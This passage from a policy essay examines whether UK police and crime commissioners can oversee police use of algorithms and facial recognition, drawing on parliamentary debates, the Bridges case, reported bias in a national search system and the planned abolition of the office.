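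The government opposed the amendment. It said it had designed the standard for departments and their arm's-length bodies, not for operationally independent police forces. It also said the records were so technical that jargon would obscure important information, and it feared that disclosing every tool, beyond the standard's existing exemptions, could reveal police tactics. According to Parallel Parliament, the government had commissioned separate work on transparency measures for the police.

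The worry about tactics is reasonable, though an amendment that kept the exemptions would address most of it. The complaint about jargon is less convincing, because a force could publish a plain summary alongside the technical record. That complaint is also somewhat at odds with Sharpe's remarks to the House in 2022, when he welcomed several forces' work exploring how the standard might suit them.

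If every force supplies complete entries to the public register that Police.AI is due to support, the police will have provided most of what the committee wanted without an Act. But the NPCC's announcement did not include the committee's penalties, and a PCC would need to know whether a missing entry meant that the force had no such tool or hadn't reported it.

### Training

Baroness Sanderson of Welton said in the November debate that the lack of any requirement to train officers in using AI, including facial recognition, was among the things that had shocked her most. She quoted a speaker at the workshop who said that a car needs an MOT and its driver also needs a licence. The committee wanted training to be mandatory. A PCC would not run the courses, but could ask how many of the officers using a tool had passed one. The APCC's evidence did little to support or oppose mandatory training,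 since Preston had treated training as an operational matter.

In January Malthouse had accepted Lord Blunkett's point that skills varied across policing. He brought up the Post Office scandal himself, in which innocent people went to prison because others believed a computer system could not be wrong. Even so, the government said in its response that it could not make police officers or judges take the training, because the College of Policing and the Judicial College were responsible for it. That was accurate, but the government did not explain why Parliament could not change who was responsible.

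There was some progress on live facial recognition. Sharpe said the College's 2022 guidance required chief officers to ensure training on how to respond to an alert, what the system could do, and how it might affect the people it scanned. A PCC can therefore check training against a definite list, but only for that technology.

### Ethics committees and elected officials

The committee's report also called for statutory local or regional ethics committees. According to Policing Insight, they would scrutinise a tool throughout its life and in the setting where the police used it, which a laboratory test before purchase cannot do. Ludford told the Lords that the version the government rejected could also veto a deployment.

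Michael and Preston were both comfortable with advice from outside panels. But a PCC did not have to have such a panel or follow its advice, so Michael and Preston's evidence does not show support for a statutory veto.

The government objected on democratic grounds. In its June response, it said ethics groups might give useful advice, but only MPs and PCCs were "empowered to act on behalf of the public", according to Computer Weekly. Malthouse had earlier suggested to the peers that Parliament was the national ethics committee, but Hamwee doubted that Parliament was qualified for the job. Sharpe objected on the same democratic grounds in November, warning that a statutory panel might override locally elected officials.

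This argument is flawed because PCCs do not make most of the decisions in question. Sharpe said in the same speech that the choice of technology was a highly operational matter for the police, and that chief constables ultimately decided when and how to use it. Because chief constables have operational independence, a PCC cannot veto a deployment. A panel that vetoed one would usually be overriding an unelected chief constable. It would override the PCC only if it blocked a purchase the PCC had agreed to.

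Parliament could also have created the committees without giving them a veto, by requiring each force to consult one before adopting a tool and to publish its reasons if it rejected the advice. Elected officials would have kept their powers, and a PCC could have compared the advice with the force's answer. The government's democratic objection does not justify its refusal to give the committees any statutory footing at all.

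Hunt also disputed the other half of the argument, that PCCs provided the necessary oversight. He told the House that he did not believe they could offer "adequate or even meaningful accountability", especially for fast-moving technology. He said they lacked the expertise and, because of low turnout in some PCC elections, the authority. His own dealings with one commissioner had given him no reassurance.

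One peer's experience of one PCC is weak evidence about the other 38. The point about expertise is stronger, because Professor Paul Taylor had told the committee that even a well-briefed PCC could know little. But PCCs can take expert advice, and certification and a register would have given them much of the information they lacked. The government refused both measures but left the responsibility with PCCs.

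Low turnout is harder to fix. A PCC whom few people voted for has a weak claim to speak for the area, although nobody votes for an appointed ethics panel. Hunt concluded that ultimate responsibility must rest with ministers and Parliament, but Malthouse had already told him that a minister could do little about a chief constable or a PCC.

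## Can commissioners oversee police algorithms? The evidence from practice

Lord Hunt based his low opinion of PCCs partly on his dealings with one of them. There is better evidence, though most of the people who gathered it were not thinking about algorithms. It helps answer three questions: whether a PCC can learn enough about a tool to challenge the force, whether residents of different areas get similar protection, and whether an election gives a PCC real authority over the subject.

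### Facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales is a good place to test the APCC's argument, because Alun Michael took a close interest in the force's cameras and judges later examined the same system. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, went to court after two deployments of live facial recognition, in a shopping street in December 2017 and near a protest at an arms fair in March 2018. He lost in the High Court in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds in August 2020. Michael had intervened in the appeal as PCC.

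The court found that the force's policies left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also found that the force's data protection impact assessment, which should set out the risks of using personal data, was flawed because the force had wrongly assumed it was not interfering with anyone's right to privacy. The force had also breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges did not find that the software was biased, and they rejected the argument that the two deployments were disproportionate.

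Michael had reassured the Lords committee that people chose the watchlist and that a person checked every match. Human choice of the watchlist was part of the problem in *Bridges*, because the rules did not limit it tightly enough. The court also held that a human check did not satisfy the equality duty. So the PCC had been asking about the right subjects, but neither his questions nor the joint ethics committee's had led to adequate written limits or a test for bias.

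Blaming a PCC for missing a legal fault that the High Court also missed would be harsh. But a PCC needs no legal training to ask whether anyone has checked that a system works equally well on black and white faces, and could refuse to fund it until someone has. The supplier's secrecy made such a check difficult, but the court did not accept that commercial confidentiality excused the force.

### What a commissioner can find out

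A PCC overseeing a less well-known tool depends even more on what the force chooses to report. *Written evidence submitted by Dr Simon Cooper*, from an Essex law scholar to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee, describes a chief constable whose own analysts prepared the force's performance figures. The chief said the PCC "has one analyst who just has a quick look at what we ...". In effect, the PCC was trusting the force's analysis. An algorithm is harder to check than crime figures, so one analyst would presumably be able to check less of it.

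Other interviewees were more positive. One chief constable said the PCC knew more about the budget and how the force worked than the old police authority ever had. Another said that constant questions from a well-informed PCC had improved the force's work, but added that colleagues elsewhere were less fortunate.

Cooper carried out only 17 anonymous 90-minute interviews, according to the University of Essex's *Report urges Home Secretary to reform police accountability* (2022). He spoke to chief constables, PCCs and the chairs of police and crime panels in five force areas, and to two national figures. Anonymity probably made them franker, but it also stops anyone checking their accounts. His submission concerns accountability in general, so it can show how much help a PCC has but not how PCCs have handled a particular algorithm.

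Training does not make up for the shortage of staff. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), Gavin Stephens, chair of the NPCC, pointed out that the police have a college to set expectations but PCCs have no equivalent. Sir Thomas Winsor, the former chief inspector of constabulary, recalled Theresa May telling him that as Home Secretary she took the biggest decisions in policing without any training. She had some very clever civil servants to help her, Winsor observed, which is support that a PCC with one analyst lacks.

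In December 2025, a serious failure to share information about retrospective facial recognition came to light. Police use this technology to compare a suspect's picture with stored photographs instead of a live camera feed. Forces run these searches on the Police National Database, which the Home Office provides in collaboration with the NPCC, according to the official *Summary* (2025) of a test of the software. The National Physical Laboratory, which ran the test, had found that the system was more likely to produce wrong matches for some groups than for others.

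Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs had known about the bias for over a year. The chiefs learned in September 2024 that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and people aged 40 or under. The NPCC then raised the confidence threshold, the score a photograph must reach before the system offers it as a possible match. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the higher threshold lasted only until the following month. The later test found that, at certain settings, the system wrongly matched black women almost 100 times as often as white women.

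The Home Office replied that trained officers reviewed every result and that it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people the police had questioned because of a false match.

Choosing a threshold means deciding how much bias to accept in return for more investigative leads. Michael had told peers that a PCC and chief constable should work out this kind of balance together. The APCC (2025) responded to the findings in a statement from four of its leads, including Darryl Preston. They said that people had known of the failures "for some time" but had not told the affected communities or "leading sector stakeholders". This implies that nobody had told the association, though they did not say so outright, and a chief constable may still have told an individual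 PCC.

The four said the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case was "more by luck than design" and that the police could not be left to assess themselves. They wanted robust and independent assessment before deployment. Their position was quite close to the Lords committee's idea of certification, and far from Michael's confidence in 2021 that the lines of accountability were clear and local. But they did not say in the statement whether a bad assessment should prevent a force from using a tool.

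Better-equipped overseers were also unaware of the bias. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Emily Keaney, the deputy information commissioner, said her office had learned of it only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Her office has specialist staff, so more expertise in PCCs' offices would not have been enough unless somebody also had a duty to send them the test results.

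### Uneven protection

The West Midlands had a more systematic way to question its analysts. In 2019 the PCC and the force set up a data ethics committee of outside members to advise both on the force's data science projects. Members could support a project, ask for changes or advise against it, but the chief constable took the final decision. The committee published its minutes.

The committee asked for more information about an early proposal for a model to identify known offenders who were likely to go on to cause serious harm. In 2020 members considered Most Serious Violence, a tool meant to predict who would commit gun or knife crime. West Midlands Police was leading its development for a national project with Home Office funding. The developers had found a coding error, and when they corrected it, the tool's accuracy fell from a claimed figure of up to 75% to below 20%. The committee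 unanimously rejected a proposal to continue, and work on the tool in that form stopped.

It is unclear how much credit the committee deserves for this, since such poor accuracy might have ended the project anyway. But the team had to explain its mistake to outsiders who published their conclusions, which most forces did not require. The Lords committee admired the arrangement, but it was not wholly detached, because its adviser, Marion Oswald, also chaired the West Midlands committee.

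A PCC elsewhere could copy the model or ignore it. The University of Essex's *New research on police and crime commissioners finds postcode lottery in accountability* (2021) described Cooper's finding that good oversight depended mainly on the calibre of the individual PCC. Some of the harshest comments came from PCCs, one of whom told Cooper that certain colleagues were "completely useless". When MPs asked Stephens to score the PCC system out of ten, he said some PCCs would get ten and others one. He eventually gave the system as a whole seven and a half.

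The problem remained for algorithms in late 2025. In *New standards body needed to stop ‘AI wild west’ in policing* (2025), the law reform organisation Justice warned that 43 forces were experimenting without transparency, technical standards or legal clarity. It wanted an independent body to set national standards.

The Police Foundation, a think tank, proposed a national technology ethics commission in its 2022 strategic review of policing. A single commission could examine a product once, instead of leaving 43 PCCs to repeat the work or skip it. The proposal got little attention in Parliament. In the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), an MP asked Rick Muir, the foundation's director, which of the review's 56 recommendations mattered most, and he chose a crime prevention agency, a licence to practise for police officers, and a reorganisation of local, regional and national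 work.

PCCs could have done more together. Donna Jones, then chair of the APCC, told the Home Affairs Committee in 2023 that PCCs owned the Police Digital Service and BlueLight Commercial. In principle, they could have used these companies to demand test results from suppliers on behalf of every force. But Muir told the same hearing that national programmes needed the agreement of every chief constable and every PCC, and he wanted binding votes instead. Without them, a single area's objection could block a common standard for algorithms.

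### Elections and panels

PCCs have a stronger claim to speak for the public than their critics sometimes allow. Turnout in the 2021 elections was 33.2%, which Winsor said was no worse than in local council elections. Roger Hirst, the commissioner for Essex, said in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024) that he had received more votes than all the county's successful council candidates put together. But Muir said that in 2015 only 10% of people could name their own PCC, although 68% had heard of the office.

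These figures concern policing as a whole. A PCC who campaigns on burglary can fairly claim support for a burglary policy, but an election four years later is a poor way to judge how they handled a risk score that few voters knew about. Muir suggested adding citizens' juries on controversial subjects such as live facial recognition. A jury could hear evidence about one tool and give the PCC an informed local view, though the PCC would still decide how much weight to give it.

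Sometimes PCCs have tried to exceed their authority. Winsor described one who had threatened to start removing her chief constable unless he sent officers to a police station she wanted to keep open. He told her this would be illegal. Cooper was concerned that some chief constables were avoiding arguments with their PCCs for fear of losing their jobs. That could make a chief slower to object if a PCC was keen on a doubtful product.

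Cooper's interviewees were scathing about police and crime panels. One PCC called the local panel "a blight on my landscape". A panel member complained of having no sanction even when the PCC's answer was obviously inadequate. Sue Woolley of the Local Government Association told MPs that a panel can veto a PCC's budget only once, and that if the PCC then takes a penny off, the panel can do nothing more.

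Cooper (2022), in *Police Relational Accountabilities*, argued that weak panels left police accountability unusually dependent on the relationship between the PCC and the chief constable. This is worrying for technology because nobody else in the area can stop the two buying a product if they get on well and both like it. The PCC may also not hear about a product until it is in use if the two are barely speaking. Cooper wanted the Home Secretary to review the Policing Protocol and issue a memorandum of understanding to give the relationship a firmer basis.

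### What the APCC said after 2021

The association said little to the Home Affairs Committee about police technology. Festus Akinbusoye, its prevention lead, appeared in November 2022 during an inquiry into policing priorities and talked mostly about vetting, mental health calls and public trust. A year later Jones mentioned facial recognition in passing, when she said that PCCs' reports from their areas helped ministers form a position on it. In January 2024 Hirst was there to discuss commissioners who also run fire services. The MPs had set the subjects, so the association's limited evidence does not mean that PCCs were ignoring algorithms, but the hearings added almost nothing to the case Michael and Preston had made.

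The House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee later returned to live facial recognition in a short inquiry. It questioned officers from the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police, a representative of the supplier NEC and the law professor Karen Yeung. No PCC was on the panel, so the peers could not ask the South Wales PCC what he had made of the force's answers about how it used its cameras.

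By 2026 the APCC had a fuller position. Its joint leads on the subject were John Tizard, the PCC for Bedfordshire, and Chris Nelson, the PCC for Gloucestershire. In *Ensuring effective and ethical governance of new technology in policing*, Tizard described the steps he had taken in his own force and the association's aim of an ethical framework with PCCs at its centre. In its March 2026 conference slides, the APCC listed the oversight methods PCCs were using, including regular meetings with chief constables, ethics committees and memoranda of understanding. It gave no example of a tool that any of these methods had changed or stopped.

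The same slides cited a survey by CENTRIC, which found that 75% of the public wanted mandatory accountability in place before the police deployed AI, but only about 20% believed it already was. The APCC accepted that the police had work to do. It welcomed the planned national AI centre, provided the centre had "tripartite governance", which in policing usually means the Home Office, chief constables and PCCs sharing responsibility. PCCs would scrutinise the centre and help chief constables buy ethically.

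This change of approach was sensible, because a PCC who watches only the local force will miss many of the important decisions if a national centre chooses and tests the products. According to the APCC, Tizard and Nelson welcomed the launch of Police.AI and looked forward to working with the Home Office on "robust and transparent governance". But they did not repeat the demand for a share in running it.

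### The plan to abolish PCCs

By then the government had decided to abolish the office. On 13 November 2025 Sarah Jones, the policing minister, told MPs that PCCs would go at the end of their terms in May 2028, subject to legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Police Reform Debate*, 2025). The government gave reasons unrelated to technology. It argued that the role had not worked, that few people knew who their PCC was, and that the office had done little to improve confidence in the police. Ministers also expected to save at least £100 million over the Parliament.

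Mayors would take over PCCs' powers in some areas, and policing and crime boards made up of council leaders in others, according to the Teesdale Mercury's *Claims county will lose out if police reforms go ahead* (2026). The mayors and boards would presumably also inherit the power to consent to a force's contracts. Police and crime panels would disappear. The November statement left much of the design for later, and ministers promised to work out the new structures with local government and the police, according to Westminster Brief's *Police Reform*.

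A board would at least have more than one person to consider a difficult purchase. One PCC interviewed by Cooper said chief constables could get the old police authorities to do whatever they wanted, but another thought the authorities had scrutinised forces in more depth than a single PCC could. Council leaders have plenty of other work, and without technical staff they would face the same difficulty as a PCC with one analyst.

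Jones said there were no plans to create mayors in Wales, and Mansfield (2026), in *Could UK policing reforms provide a roadmap to devolved policing in Wales?*, reported that Wales would need its own system of police governance. South Wales, where the *Bridges* case arose, is therefore among the areas where arrangements for police governance are least certain.

Emily Spurrell, the APCC's chair, objected that ministers had not consulted PCCs on the plan to abolish them. She warned of an accountability vacuum just as the government was creating a stronger national centre for policing. Joy Allen, the PCC for Durham, called the plan ill thought through and said it would undermine public confidence. Westminster Brief's *Police Reform* (2025) reports that a peer asked in the Lords why the government had announced abolition before publishing its wider plans for police reform. Spurrell's point about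 timing is persuasive for algorithms, because local oversight would be changing hands while forces were being encouraged to use more AI. It is less persuasive as a defence of PCCs, since the bias in the national database had gone unchallenged while they were in office.

William Webster, the BSCC, had a related worry that Parliament would focus so much on abolition and force mergers that it would neglect the new oversight rules for facial recognition, Police Professional reported.

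Abolishing PCCs needs an Act of Parliament. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government would legislate as soon as parliamentary time allowed (Parallel Parliament, *National Police Service Debate*, 2026). The government changed that summer (Ghazi, *What is Before Parliament?*, 2026), but in September Mansfield still described abolition as planned. Until an Act takes effect, PCCs keep their duty to hold chief constables to account, including for any algorithms their forces use.
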